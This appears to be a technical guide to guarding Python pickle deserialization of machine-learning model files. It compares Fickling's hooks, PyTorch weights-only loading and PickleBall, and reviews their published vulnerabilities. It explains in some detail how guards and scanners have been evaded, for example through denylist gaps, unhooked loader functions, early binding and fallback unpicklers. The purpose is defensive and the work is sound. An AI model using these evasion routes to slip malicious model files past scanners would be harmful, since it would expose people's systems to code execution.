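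Startup files can also be misused by anyone who can write to the package folder. Dower decided against putting Python's audit functions in a separate module, partly because a single line in a `.pth` file could have replaced that module with one that did nothing. The functions went into `sys` instead, which would be much harder to replace without breaking the program.

### Fickling's two designs

Fickling has both a scan-then-load hook and an enforcing hook. One line of code enables either, and it is hard to tell from the function names how differently they work.

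`always_check_safety()` installs the scan-then-load hook. When the program loads a pickle, Fickling first uses its own imitation of the pickle machine to convert the file into equivalent Python code without running it. Where the real unpickler would call a function and push the result onto the stack, Fickling writes a line of code that assigns the call's result to a variable.

Several analysis passes then examine that code. One compares imports with a denylist, another looks for dangerous calls such as `eval`, and another looks for results that the pickle never uses. An unused result is suspicious because a legitimate model normally needs the objects it builds, while an attacker may care only about what a call does. Trail of Bits' *Relishing new Fickling features for securing ML systems* treats an unused result as weaker evidence than an unsafe import, but worth reporting because it can help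 expose files designed to evade detection.

If the passes together rate the file LIKELY_SAFE, the hook loads it. Otherwise it raises `UnsafeFileError`, which includes a report. In an example on the PyPI page, a pickle calls `eval` on a string containing a short list. The report contains the rating OVERTLY_MALICIOUS and the reasons for it, which are the call to `eval` and the unused result.

`activate_safe_ml_environment()` installs the enforcing hook. It replaces the unpickler with a custom one that checks each requested import against an allowlist of names from machine-learning libraries and raises an exception at the first name not on the list. It doesn't convert the pickle into code or rate its safety. According to Trail of Bits, users can switch the protection on and off at different points in a program. They can also permit extra names with the `also_allow` argument.

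The scan-then-load hook can use more information about a file than the enforcing hook, including a call's arguments and what happens to its result. It also refuses a bad file before any of the file's instructions run. However, its imitation of the unpickler must follow the same steps as the real one, and its passes must recognise what is dangerous in the resulting code. The enforcing hook depends instead on its allowlist and on every load reaching it.

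Trail of Bits warned in *Relishing new Fickling features* that restricted unpicklers, which include the enforcing hook, "are not a foolproof solution". By September 2025, however, the company was offering one. It had reviewed published research and concluded that an allowlist of suitably harmless imports blocks every known pickle attack technique. It still advises users to avoid pickle if they can.

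### Errors inherited from the analyser

A scan-then-load hook loads whatever its analyser approves, so a mistake in the analysis can let an attacker run code. vuln.today's *Fickling* lists eleven CVE entries for the tool from December 2025 to October 2026, and all of them concern the analysis.

Sometimes the passes missed a dangerous call, or the call was absent from the code they examined. Before version 0.1.7, the converter left out imports of Python's built-in functions. Most of these functions are harmless, but some can import modules or run text as code. The fix described in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1370* includes the import whenever the function is dangerous.

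Another omission involved OBJ, an old pickle instruction that calls a class to create an object. Fickling's simulation put the call on its stack but generated no code for it. If the pickle then discarded the result, the call was missing from the program that all nine analysis passes examined. Version 0.1.8 fixed this, according to GitLab's *GHSA-mxhj-88fx-4pcv* (2026).

The same release dealt with a flaw in which the call did appear in the code, but a certain order of instructions kept it from triggering either the check for dangerous calls or the check for unused results. OSV's *GHSA-mhc9-48gj-9gp3* (2026) records that a pickle could open network connections and create files while Fickling rated it LIKELY_SAFE. The person who reported the flaw blamed an overly generous rule about which functions the analyser may trust, and proposed replacing it with a carefully chosen list. Trail of Bits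 replied that the analysis was working as intended and added the few potentially unsafe modules to the denylist. That closes the routes in the report, but the tool's safety still depends on the denylist being complete.

The denylist has had many gaps. GitLab's *GHSA-83pf-v6qq-pwmr* concerns network modules that were missing until version 0.1.8. In March 2026, three more modules were found to be missing. According to GitLab's *GHSA-r48f-3986-4f9c* (2026), this gap and faults in the analysis allowed a pickle to read any file the server could read, and `fickling.load()` returned the contents as though they were the model. CVE-2026-14534 concerns another three missing modules, one of which can start any program on the computer. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2149* (2026), version 0.1.11 fixed that flaw.

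A gap can also make a rating too mild. Up to version 0.1.6, Fickling rated pickles that used Python's `cProfile` module to run code as SUSPICIOUS instead of OVERTLY_MALICIOUS. A program that blocked only the worst rating would have loaded them, which is a good reason to accept only files rated LIKELY_SAFE.

Fickling's analyser did have an allowlist pass, which should have caught imports that the denylist missed, but a flaw listed as CVE-2026-14535 made it skip them. To avoid reporting the same import twice, the passes shared a record of what they had already reported. The denylist pass added every import it inspected to this record, including those it had not flagged, so the allowlist pass skipped them all. *CVE-2026-14535* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes each pass as working properly by itself. Separate tests of the two would therefore not have revealed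 the fault, but a test of the complete tool could have, using a pickle that imports a harmless name on neither list. The flaw affects versions up to 0.1.11, and INCIBE's references point to release 0.1.12 for the fix.

None of these advisories lists `activate_safe_ml_environment()` among the affected functions. Those on OBJ and on the order of instructions list the same five interfaces, including `always_check_safety()` and the context manager. The two CVEs published in July, 14534 and 14535, list `check_safety()` and `fickling.load()`. An omission from an advisory doesn't prove that anyone tested the enforcing hook, but the hook's design also suggests that it is unaffected. The hook never reads the converted code, so a call missing from that code doesn't affect it. The pickle must import the function before calling it, and the hook checks that import against its own allowlist. The broken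 allowlist pass was part of the analyser, which the enforcing hook doesn't use.

Two further CVEs, published on 30 October 2026, affect the analyser up to version 0.1.12. It misjudges what certain imports can do (CVE-2026-118938) and treats certain dangerous calls as harmless (CVE-2026-16760). vuln.today lists no fix for either. Version 0.1.13 followed four days later, but its PyPI page mentions neither flaw, so users of `always_check_safety()` and `fickling.load()` should assume both are still open until Trail of Bits confirms a fix. The entries don't name the enforcing hook.

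### Checking a file and then reopening it

Scanning a model file protects a program only if the program then loads exactly what was scanned. Fickling's `is_likely_safe()` function takes a file path and returns a yes or no. If the answer is yes, the program opens the path again to load the model. Anyone who can write to the file's folder can replace the file between the two steps. This is a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw.

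On a laptop with one user, an attacker who can swap files has probably compromised the machine already. The risk from swapped files is greater in a shared folder or a download cache that several people's jobs can write to. It is greater still when a program scans a model at a web address and downloads it afterwards, because an attacker who controls the server can send a clean file for the scan and a malicious one for the later download. A model repository can also change between two downloads, unless the program requests the same exact version both times.

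The remedy is to read the file once and use the same bytes for the analysis and the load. `fickling.load()` does this by passing the pickle to `pickle.loads`, which reads from memory. The short guard at the start of this section instead keeps the file open. This usually protects it if someone puts a new file at the same path, but someone could still overwrite the open file's contents between the analysis and the load. A safer version would make a private copy of the file before the analysis and use that copy for both steps.

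```python
import io

def guarded_load(file, **options):
    start = file.tell()
    copy = io.BytesIO(file.read())        # read the file once, into memory
    if not looks_safe(copy):
        raise pickle.UnpicklingError("model refused")
    copy.seek(0)
    model = ordinary_load(copy, **options)
    file.seek(start + copy.tell())        # move to the end of this pickle
    return model
```

The second-to-last line matters because some files contain several pickles in a row. In PyTorch's older format, for example, the loader reads each pickle from where the previous one ended. For a model of many gigabytes, an in-memory copy may take too much memory. The program can instead copy the file to a folder where no other user can write, then check and load it there.

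An enforcing hook avoids the problem by checking each name as the unpickler passes it during the load, so if someone swaps the file beforehand, the hook checks the new file's imports.

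## Deciding which names a model may import

An enforcing hook checks each import against a list, so its safety depends on what the list contains. The list can be a denylist of names to refuse or an allowlist of names to permit. The choice matters most for names that the list's author didn't consider, which a denylist lets through and an allowlist blocks.

### Why a denylist stays incomplete

A complete denylist would name every callable that can run code, in every package the loading computer might have installed. Trail of Bits considers this impossible in practice, because it would mean going through virtually every Python library. New versions of those libraries appear all the time, and whoever writes a denylist never sees a company's in-house packages.

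A function's name may also reveal little about what its code can do. In 2025, Trail of Bits got a pickle past Hugging Face's scanners. It imported a function that an attacker could use to download a different model and load it in place of the original. Machine-learning software often downloads models, so this import doesn't look suspicious.

Kellas and colleagues examined why ModelScan missed nine malicious files in their tests. Five called functions that its denylist lacked. Three used functions such as `numpy.load` to bring in more harmful content while the model was loading, which ModelScan couldn't detect from the file alone. The ninth contained several STOP instructions, and ModelScan stopped reading at the first. A developer can fix that last bug, but the other eight files exploited limits that any denylist has.

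A gap in an allowlist is easier to notice than a gap in a denylist. If the allowlist lacks a name that a harmless model needs, the guard blocks the model and reports the missing name, and someone can then decide whether to add it. A name missing from a denylist produces no error, so the gap may remain until a researcher or an attacker finds it.

Allowlists are practical because most models import very few callables. Kellas and colleagues recorded the imports in models from 16 libraries. For 12 of the libraries, the models used three to five different callables. For the other four, they used 18 to 63, and those libraries account for most of the trouble that allowlists cause.

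Trail of Bits reviewed the names on Fickling's list of permitted imports by hand. PyTorch's developers supply a short list that users can extend. Kellas and colleagues built a research tool, PickleBall, that works out a separate list for each type of model from the source code of the library that defines that type.

### Fickling's hand-reviewed list

Trail of Bits counts an import as harmless only if it meets all four of these conditions:

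- **It can't run code or lead to code being run.** This applies whether the code arrives as Python source, compiled Python, a shell command or a custom hook (a function that the program will call later).
- **It can't read or set the attributes or items of an object.** Python's `getattr`, which returns an attribute when given its name, fails this test. Python objects have many links to one another, and a file that can follow them may get from a harmless object to a dangerous function without importing that function by name.
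- **It can't import other objects or return references to objects already in memory.** Otherwise the file could use it as a second import mechanism, one that the guard doesn't check.
- **It can't start another round of deserialization, even indirectly.** Deserialization means rebuilding objects from stored data. A function that loads a second pickle might use an unpickler that has no guard, which is why `numpy.load` is a poor candidate for any allowlist.

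Only the first condition rules out obviously dangerous functions like `eval`. The other three rule out functions that are harmless by themselves but could help a file reach a harmful one. The two functions once missing from picklescan's denylist were of this kind.

To build the list, Trail of Bits took 3,000 pickle files from the most popular repositories on Hugging Face, inspected their imports and included the innocuous ones. It then tested Fickling on a clean set of files from public Hugging Face repositories and a malicious set, which it made by injecting harmful instructions into files from the clean set. Fickling caught all the malicious files and accepted 99% of the clean ones.

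Injected instructions normally have to import something harmful, such as `os.system`, and an allowlist refuses every name that isn't on it, so the 100% result is unsurprising. It confirms that the check works and that none of the chosen payloads could run on permitted names alone. A determined attacker would read the public list and try to build an attack entirely from names on it. The defence against that is the manual review of each name, which this test didn't measure.

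The 99% figure also calls for caution because Trail of Bits doesn't say whether the clean test files were separate from the 3,000 it used to build the list. If the sets overlapped, the figure partly measures how well the list fits the files it came from, and Fickling could accept a smaller share of new files. Even if the sets were separate, the result would apply mainly to popular models, so someone who works with an unusual library would do well to test the hook on their own files before relying on the figure.

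Trail of Bits plans to keep expanding the list so that Fickling refuses fewer harmless models. Upgrading Fickling can therefore change which imports a program accepts, so a cautious team will compare the old and new lists first. The main drawback of this approach, as Kellas and colleagues point out, is that experts have to keep auditing the list as libraries change.

### PyTorch's short list

PyTorch's weights-only loading has a narrower purpose. PyTorch recommends saving a model as a "state dict", a dictionary that maps the name of each group of weights to a tensor, and building the model from ordinary code. Loading a state dict requires only a few callables, so the default list of allowed callables can be short.

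PyTorch implements the mode as a separate unpickler with its own code for each pickle instruction. Debian's copy of *_weights_only_unpickler.py* from version 2.6.0 shows how it handles an import. At a GLOBAL instruction, the unpickler reads the two names, translates any old Python 2 names, and joins them into a single string such as `torch.Size`. It looks up this string in a dictionary of functions and classes that PyTorch has already loaded. If it finds the string, it pushes the matching object onto the stack. If not, it stops the load with an error.

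Loading a file never causes the unpickler to import a module, so a hostile file can't use the unpickler to run a module's top-level code.

The default list contains PyTorch's tensor, storage and number types, the functions that rebuild tensors, and a few basic Python types such as `set`, `complex` and `OrderedDict` (a dictionary that preserves the order of its entries). According to a comment in the source, NumPy's functions are missing because PyTorch's developers don't control them. The developers instead permit a PyTorch function that handles NumPy data, because they maintain that code.

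The unpickler also checks the instructions that use an imported object. REDUCE may call only callables on the list, and NEWOBJ may create only instances of listed classes. BUILD may set the state of only a few tensor-related types and other listed types. These checks can catch objects that the check on GLOBAL misses. A permitted function could return another function or class, which would reach the stack without going through GLOBAL. An ordinary unpickler with a check only in find_class would let the file call it.

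PyTorch 2.6.0 also rejects any pickle instruction it doesn't implement, including STACK_GLOBAL, INST and the EXT family. PyTorch doesn't need these because it normally saves files in an older pickle protocol that uses GLOBAL. Rejecting them leaves an attacker fewer instructions to use.

Users can extend the list in two ways. `torch.serialization.add_safe_globals` permits a callable until the program removes it or ends. `safe_globals` permits it only within a `with` block:

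```python
with torch.serialization.safe_globals([MyTensor]):
    weights = torch.load("weights.pt", weights_only=True)
```

The program passes the class itself, so the program's author has already chosen to import it. A module name in the file doesn't cause any import.

A file can call a permitted class with any arguments, which runs the class's normal setup code, and can use BUILD to fill in the object's attributes. If the class has a `__setstate__` method, BUILD runs it. The example in PyTorch's documentation therefore tells users to check that `MyTensor` is safe when the file could have come from anyone.

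In version 2.6.0, `safe_globals` adds the name to a list that all threads share, so another thread loading a file at the same time gets the same permission. Leaving the `safe_globals` block removes the name from the list, even if the program had earlier added it with `add_safe_globals`. This fails safely, but it can confuse users when a model that loaded earlier no longer loads.

Users can't add anything from `sys`, `os`, `posix` or `nt`. (The last two contain the operating-system functions behind `os` on Unix-like systems and Windows, respectively.) This small denylist guards against the worst mistakes, but it doesn't include `subprocess`, the standard module for starting other programs. A user who adds a `subprocess` function can still give a model file control of the computer.

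Libraries can also add names to the list. NVIDIA's *core.safe_globals*, a reference page for its model-training library Megatron Core, describes a function that registers the library's own classes with PyTorch. A program that uses such a library may therefore accept more names than its author realises. Calling `torch.serialization.get_safe_globals()` after all the imports shows the names that users and libraries have added.

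### Flaws in the restricted loader

For years, PyTorch's official documentation treated weights-only loading as safe. In April 2025, an advisory credited to Ji'an Zhou of Alibaba Cloud showed that a model file could run code even in this mode. The flaw, CVE-2025-32434, affects PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier and was fixed in 2.6.0, according to OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025).

Published explanations of the cause differ. Zhou and Song (2025), in *Safe Harbor or Hostile Waters*, a talk at the security conference DEF CON, describe how weights-only loading also accepted files in TorchScript, PyTorch's format for saving a model as a program that a separate engine runs. They used several flaws they found in that engine to run code. In Red Hat's *CVE-2025-32434 python-torch* (2025), a bug report for the Linux distribution Fedora, Alexander Lent examined the change that fixed the flaw and identified a different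 format, an old one based on TAR archives. PyTorch could load those files only unsafely, and did so even when the caller asked for weights-only loading. The patch Fedora adapted for its older PyTorch version makes `torch.load` refuse TAR files in weights-only mode.

In both accounts, `torch.load` accepted a format that the restricted unpickler didn't fully control. A dangerous name on the allowlist was not the cause in either account, so a stricter list would not have helped. The fix for such a flaw is to refuse any format that the restricted unpickler can't handle.

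Weights-only loading was not yet the default in the affected versions, so the people exposed were mostly those who had turned it on for protection. Some had no newer version readily available. Fedora 42 was still affected in December 2025, eight months after the advisory.

Another flaw in weights-only loading, made public on 27 January 2026, let a malicious file corrupt the program's memory and possibly run code. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1856* (2026), which again credits Zhou, describes two faults in the restricted unpickler. The SETITEM and SETITEMS instructions, which store entries in a dictionary, also worked on other types of object, and a file could declare a number of elements that didn't match the data in the archive. The first fault is visible in the 2.6.0 source, where the code for adding to a list checks that the target is a list, but the code for SETITEM doesn't check that its target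 is a dictionary. PyTorch 2.10.0 fixed both faults, so anyone who relies on weights-only loading should use at least that version.

An allowlist doesn't prevent memory corruption, because the attack exploits how the unpickler handles data and needs no forbidden import. PyTorch's *Serialization semantics*, as revised in October 2025, warns that memory corruption might still be possible in its weights-only loading mode, and that the mode doesn't prevent denial of service (a file that crashes the program or exhausts its memory). It also warns that a file can load without trouble and still produce objects that cause memory corruption when the program uses them. For example, a program might use a loaded tensor of positions to build a sparse tensor, which stores only some of its entries. Bad positions could make the program read or write outside the tensor's memory. Code that uses a loaded model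 therefore also has to check the model's values.

### PickleBall's derived policies

NVIDIA's page also describes a small unpickler for one kind of data that permits only the types the library's own saving function can produce. This is a good rule for any allowlist, but someone has to work out what those types are, and most libraries have far more classes than this function handles.

PickleBall analyzes a library's source code, without running it, and automatically produces a policy for which names one class of model may import. It doesn't need the training program, which publishers rarely share. The design assumes that a class definition shows most of what a saved object of that class will contain.

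Kellas and colleagues illustrate the method with their tensor class, whose `__reduce__` returns a function that reads weights. The simplified version below has a model with one such tensor.

```python
class Tensor:
    def __reduce__(self):
        return (read_weights, (self.filename,))

class Model:
    def __init__(self, weights: Tensor):
        self.weights = weights
```

PickleBall examines classes one at a time from a queue that at first contains only `Model`. If the class has a `__reduce__` method, PickleBall permits the returned callable as both an import and a call, and adds the types of the callable's arguments to the queue. Otherwise, it permits the class as an import and adds the class's subclasses and the types of its attributes to the queue.

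| Class examined | What PickleBall finds | Added to permitted imports | Added to permitted calls | Added to the queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `Model` | No `__reduce__`; an attribute of type `Tensor` | `Model` | Nothing | `Tensor` |
| `Tensor` | `__reduce__` returns `read_weights` and a filename | `read_weights` | `read_weights` | No further library classes |

The filename is text, which a pickle stores directly, so the analysis ends there. `Tensor` is on neither list because a normal file restores the tensor by calling `read_weights` and does not contain its class name. PickleBall includes subclasses because an attribute declared as one type may hold a more specialised version of it. Each class can enter the queue only once, so the process always finishes. The analysis took 9 to 30 seconds for each of the 16 libraries on a laptop, and needs repeating only when the library's code changes.

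PickleBall replaces the pickle module with a modified version that keeps separate lists of allowed imports and allowed calls. A check in `find_class` can't control the two separately. A file may import `Model` and create a blank instance with NEWOBJ, but it may not use REDUCE to call `Model` with arbitrary arguments.

The import lists for the 16 libraries contained between 767 and 1,816 names, although the test models from any one library used at most 63. PickleBall can't always determine which type an attribute will hold, so it permits many classes that no real file uses. The lists of permitted calls contained only 61 to 64 names. A reviewer could read 64 functions in a few days but could hardly check 1,816 classes as carefully.

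The modified unpickler identifies callables by name, so an attacker might import a permitted class and try to rename it to match a permitted call. PickleBall prevents this by blocking BUILD from changing the attributes that hold a callable's name and module.

**Stub objects.** Some files contain references to callables that the policy omits but the program never uses. For example, a training script may attach its settings or output paths to a model just before saving it, even though the class definition doesn't include them. If PickleBall refused the whole file on reaching such a reference, it would reject a usable model because of data the program never uses.

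When a file requests a name outside the policy, PickleBall therefore puts a stub on the stack instead of the real callable. The stub records the name and raises a security exception if anything calls it or tries to use its contents. If an attacker adds an import of `os.system` to the example file and a REDUCE instruction to call it, the import produces a stub and the call ends the load with an exception. If the attacker instead hides the reference in one of the model's methods, to run after loading, the stub raises the exception when the program uses that method.

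Stubs let more models load, but a program can no longer treat a finished load as proof that the file was clean. A security exception may come hours later, while the model is answering a request, so the program has to handle it there as well. Kellas and colleagues ran the models that had loaded with stubs on larger sets of test data. None raised a security exception, and all gave the same results as when loaded with the ordinary unpickler.

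PickleBall loaded 79.8% of the harmless models it was tested on. The median slowdown was 1.75% compared with the pure-Python unpickler. A program that normally uses the faster C version would slow down more, mostly when running the pickle instructions rather than when reading the weights.

The method also needs more preparation than the short example suggests. PickleBall can't analyse classes written in C, so the researchers took the rules for PyTorch's own modules partly from the weights-only list. They also had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries before the analysis would work properly. The program also needs the model's expected class before it loads the file, which is easy to provide in an application built around one library but hard in a service that accepts any model its customers upload.

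### What a permitted name still allows

The policy in the small example permits `read_weights`, but the model file supplies the filename passed to it. An attacker could name another file on the victim's computer, and the function would try to read it. Whether this does harm depends on what the function does with the contents and where the program later sends the model. A list of permitted names can't prevent this, because the model needs `read_weights`.

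A broader version of this problem arises when an attacker combines permitted callables. One function might return an object that another uses in a way its author never intended. Kellas and colleagues compare this to return-to-libc attacks, in which an attacker calls functions already in the program instead of adding new code. They knew of no such attack against PickleBall or weights-only loading when they wrote, but they couldn't rule one out.

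Trail of Bits chooses imports for Fickling's list by whether they are harmless, while PickleBall chooses them by whether the library needs them. If a library's `__reduce__` method returned a function that could run commands, PickleBall would permit that function because legitimate models use it. Trail of Bits' conditions would exclude it, so those models wouldn't load. Someone writing a list can apply both tests and permit a name only if the model needs it and the code behind it is harmless.

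The way a guard compares names also affects how much it permits. In newer pickle versions, an object name may contain dots, which tell the unpickler to look up an attribute of an attribute. A guard that permits everything in a trusted module may then permit whatever that module has imported, including modules that can run commands. A list should therefore contain exact pairs of module and object names, with no wildcards. Kellas and colleagues discuss a 2022 study by Nan-Jung Huang and others of ways to bypass restricted unpicklers. If an unpickler forbids nested lookups and indexing, as PickleBall and weights-only loading do, an attacker using the study's method has to search the permitted names by hand.

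All of these lists also depend on each name still referring to the code someone reviewed. Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026) showed in *ShadowPickle* that allowlists, including the one in weights-only loading, accept a name without checking the code behind it. Protection therefore also requires controlling which Python packages and files are on the computer that loads the model.

### Reviewing a request to add a name

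Most requests to allow a name begin with an error. Suppose a speech model fails to load because its file refers to `speechkit.training.Schedule`, a class in a library that the company already uses. PyTorch's error message includes the class name and the function call that would permit it, with advice to make that call only if the user trusts the class. A hurried user may paste the call into the program without checking the class. But the name comes from the file, so an attacker may have chosen it, and even a respected publisher's library can contain callables that an attacker could misuse. Python itself, for example, includes `subprocess`, which can run system commands.

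The reviewer should first list every name the file requests, without loading it. For PyTorch files, `torch.serialization.get_unsafe_globals_in_checkpoint` returns the names not yet permitted. The list can be incomplete because some types are created only during loading. According to PyTorch, NumPy's number types are one example. Even an incomplete list may be enough to reject the file. If it includes `os.system`, the reviewer doesn't need to examine `Schedule`.

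The reviewer should next find out why the model needs the class. PickleBall's rules can be applied by hand to a single name by searching the library's source code for an attribute of that type, or for a `__reduce__` method that returns it. If `Schedule` only controls the speed of training, a program that just runs the model doesn't need it. The publisher may be willing to save the file again without it, preferably as a state dict. If nothing in the library explains why the model needs the class, the reviewer should not allow the import.

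If the model does need the class, the reviewer has to read its code on the assumption that an attacker controls every argument. For a function, this means following the other functions it calls until it is clear what each argument can affect. For a class, the relevant code includes `__new__`, `__init__`, `__setstate__` and any methods that pickle uses to add items, whether the class defines them or inherits them. Trail of Bits' four conditions serve as the test. Certain features should usually lead to a refusal:

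- an argument that names a module, function or attribute to look up
- an argument that is itself a function, which the code then calls
- a path or web address from which the code loads another object
- text that the code evaluates or passes to the operating system

Opening a file only to read numbers is less clear-cut. The reviewer has to consider which files the program can read and who will see the result.

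A class can pass this test and still be dangerous in combination with something already on the list. Checking every combination isn't realistic, but the reviewer can check whether the new callable returns functions, classes or modules, since a file can do the most with those. According to Fickling's PyPI page, users who can't judge an import can submit it on GitHub, where Trail of Bits can review it and add it to the public list if possible.

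An approved name should get the narrowest permission that works. In PyTorch, that is a `safe_globals` block around the one load that needs it. Fickling's `also_allow` applies to every pickle the program loads while the hook is active, so a name added for one model also becomes available to a malicious one. Loading the model that needs the extra name in a separate process avoids this. The record of the decision should include the package version the reviewer read. A later release can change what `Schedule` does without changing its name, so an upgrade is a reason to review the code again.

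Finally, someone should test that the model loads with the changed list and that a pickle still fails to load if it tries to import a harmless name outside the list. The second test is easy to forget because everything appears to work without it.

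## Making sure every load passes through the guard

Even a good allowlist can't protect a program that loads files without checking them against it. Python has several functions and classes that can start an unpickler, and machine-learning libraries don't all use the same ones. A guard can therefore block a malicious file when one function loads it but not run when another does. Fickling's developers fixed this problem twice between November 2025 and March 2026.

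### The functions Fickling missed

Fickling's `always_check_safety()` hook, which scans a file before loading it, at first covered only `pickle.load`. An older manual, available as a copy on GitHub, mentions checks only "every time pickle.load() is used". A November 2025 commit extended the hook to the `Unpickler` class, and so to PyTorch's newer files. Judging by the dates on Snyk's page about Fickling, the first release after that commit was version 0.1.6, on 15 December 2025.

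The hook still missed `pickle.loads`, `_pickle.load` and `_pickle.loads`. A program that receives a model over a network or from a database is likely to use `pickle.loads`, which reads from memory.

Python's `pickle` module imports `load` and `loads` from the C module `_pickle`, so each function can be called through either module. Replacing a function in only one module leaves the original available in the other.

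The advisory on this flaw, GHSA-wccx-j62j-r448, includes the test that exposed it. The reporter made a pickle that calls a function for starting other programs, then replaced that function with a stand-in that only recorded calls. With `always_check_safety()` active, `pickle.load` raised `UnsafeFileError` without calling the stand-in, but `pickle.loads` read the same bytes and called it.

The fix adds three assignments to `run_hook()`, one for each missing function. It was released in version 0.1.9 on 3 March 2026, the day before the advisory. Anyone who relies on `always_check_safety()` in an older version should upgrade. The reporter also wrote two regression tests, which fail if a later change brings the flaw back.

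A better analyser would have made no difference here, because `pickle.loads` never passed the file to it.

### Code that copied a function before the guard started

Even a guard that replaces all these names can miss code that copied one of them before the replacement. The example below uses a harmless list and a guard that blocks every load.

```python
import pickle
from pickle import loads            # makes a second reference to the function

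data = pickle.dumps([1, 2, 3])

def refuse(*args, **options):
    raise pickle.UnpicklingError("refused")

pickle.loads = refuse               # install the guard

loads(data)                         # returns [1, 2, 3]
pickle.loads(data)                  # raises UnpicklingError
```

The separate name `loads` still refers to Python's original function. This is called early binding because the function is chosen before the code needs to call it.

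Early binding can also happen without an import statement. In `def read(path, loader=pickle.load)`, Python stores `pickle.load` as the default when it defines `read`. A dictionary that maps file extensions to loading functions stores those functions when Python creates the dictionary. The package cloudpickle, which extends pickle to more kinds of object, copies `load` and `loads` from `pickle` when a program imports cloudpickle. If the guard starts after that import, `cloudpickle.load` is unguarded.

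The remedy is to start the guard first, as Fickling's current instructions require. CVE Reports (2026), a site that publishes write-ups of security flaws, also advises searching the program's code for `from pickle import loads`. The installed libraries are worth searching too, since the program's author may never have read them.

Someone can easily break the order later by adding an import above the guard, perhaps of a small in-house module that imports PyTorch. A few lines of code placed before the guard can catch this mistake.

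```python
import sys

too_early = {"torch", "numpy", "joblib", "pandas"} & sys.modules.keys()
if too_early:
    raise RuntimeError(f"imported before the guard: {too_early}")
```

`sys.modules` holds every module that the program has imported so far. The names in the first set should match the libraries the program uses.

### What torch.load uses

A guard installed after PyTorch is imported is more likely to work than Fickling's advice might suggest. In PyTorch's source code, `torch.load` defines a new subclass of `pickle.Unpickler` each time it loads a ZIP-format file, so it uses whatever class has that name at the time.

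PyTorch has saved files in ZIP format by default since version 1.6.0, according to its notes on saving and loading, but `torch.load` still reads two older formats. A file in the newer of these two starts with five pickles, which hold the magic number, a version number, some facts about the system that saved the file, the model's objects, and a list of keys for the weights that follow. `torch.load` reads the model's objects with a subclass of `pickle.Unpickler` and the other four pickles with `pickle.load`.

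A guard that replaces only `pickle.load` will therefore miss the largest and most complicated pickle in the file. One that replaces only the `Unpickler` class will miss the other four, which an attacker can also use, as the magic-number flaw in picklescan showed. The oldest format, based on TAR, also needs both replacements.

With weights-only loading on, `torch.load` uses PyTorch's own unpickler for the ZIP format and the five-pickle format, and refuses TAR files. No replacement in the `pickle` module affects it. That is acceptable as long as the mode stays on, because PyTorch's unpickler has its own allowlist. But a program can lose the mode without anyone writing `weights_only=False`:

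- **The caller supplies a pickle module.** `torch.load` accepts a `pickle_module` argument, which tells it where to find the unpickler. If the caller uses this argument and doesn't set `weights_only`, PyTorch turns the mode off. The physics experiment Belle II has a module for this purpose with its own `Unpickler` class, listed in Belle II's *PickleModule Class Reference*. Whether a guard covers such a class depends on how its author built it.
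- **Someone sets an environment variable.** If `TORCH_FORCE_NO_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD` is 1, PyTorch turns the mode off for every call that doesn't set `weights_only`, and prints a warning.

An administrator can prevent both by setting `TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD` to 1, which overrides `weights_only=False` in the code. Calls that supply a pickle module then stop with an error, as do calls that load a file requiring a callable outside PyTorch's list. The setting therefore suits programs that load only state dicts or have already added the required names to the list.

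### What the other libraries use

`pickle.Unpickler` is normally the fast unpickler written in C. The slower, pure-Python version is a separate class, `pickle._Unpickler`, so a guard that replaces only `pickle.Unpickler` doesn't cover it.

joblib does use the slow one. In the versions released in 2025, it defines a subclass of `pickle._Unpickler` when a program imports it, and `joblib.load` runs that subclass. If the file contains a NumPy array of arbitrary Python objects, joblib calls `pickle.load` to read the array, so one call to `joblib.load` can involve both unpicklers.

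NumPy's 2025 versions use `pickle.load`, which they look up each time.

The `read_pickle` function in the data-analysis library pandas also starts by calling `pickle.load`. If that raises certain errors, such as `ImportError` or `TypeError`, pandas treats the file as coming from an older version and retries with a subclass of `pickle._Unpickler`, which bypasses a guard on `pickle.load`. To prevent this retry, the guard must refuse files by raising a different error, such as `pickle.UnpicklingError`.

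For each of these loaders, the table shows which guard placements check the load. The entry for PyTorch's package format, which can bundle a model with Python code, is based on Debian's *_package_unpickler.py*.

| Load | What it uses, and when it looks it up | `pickle.load` and `loads` | `pickle.Unpickler` | `pickle._Unpickler` | Audit event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `torch.load`, ZIP format, weights-only off | A subclass of `pickle.Unpickler`, defined at each call | No | Yes | No | Yes |
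| `torch.load`, older formats, weights-only off | `pickle.load` and a subclass of `pickle.Unpickler`, both at each call | All but the model's objects | The model's objects | No | Yes |
| `torch.load`, weights-only on | PyTorch's own unpickler | No | No | No | No |
| PyTorch package | A subclass of `pickle._Unpickler` with its own way of finding names, defined at import | No | No | No | No |
| `joblib.load` | A subclass of `pickle._Unpickler`, defined at import; `pickle.load` at each call for arrays of Python objects | Arrays of Python objects | No | The rest of the file | Yes |
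| `numpy.load` with `allow_pickle=True` | `pickle.load`, when it reads the array | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| `pandas.read_pickle` | `pickle.load` at each call; after an error, a subclass of `pickle._Unpickler` defined at import | First attempt | No | Second attempt | Yes |

A guard that works by replacement needs to cover all three `pickle` columns. The audit event covers the same loads by itself, but an audit hook has the drawbacks already described. Neither approach checks a PyTorch package, so a program that doesn't need that format should refuse it.

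The guard can start after joblib or pandas and still cover the slow unpickler, `_Unpickler`. Unlike the built-in `Unpickler`, it is a normal Python class, so a program can overwrite its `find_class` method.

```python
import pickle

ordinary_find_class = pickle._Unpickler.find_class

def guarded_find_class(self, module, name):
    if (module, name) not in PERMITTED:
        raise pickle.UnpicklingError(f"{module}.{name} refused")
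    return ordinary_find_class(self, module, name)

pickle._Unpickler.find_class = guarded_find_class
```

Python looks up inherited methods at call time, so joblib's subclass uses the guarded method as soon as the guard starts, even though joblib defined the subclass earlier.

### Subclasses that override find_class

Several libraries define their own `find_class`, usually to cope with names that have changed since someone saved the file. The guard's effect then depends on whether the library's method passes the request to its parent class.

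PyTorch's method passes most requests on to the parent's method, but it handles the names of its storage types itself, turning them into a small object that records the number type. It also changes the old module name `torch.tensor` to `torch._tensor` before calling the parent's method. A guard in the parent class therefore receives the new name, while a static scanner would report the old one from the file, so an allowlist copied from a scanner's output may refuse a harmless model.

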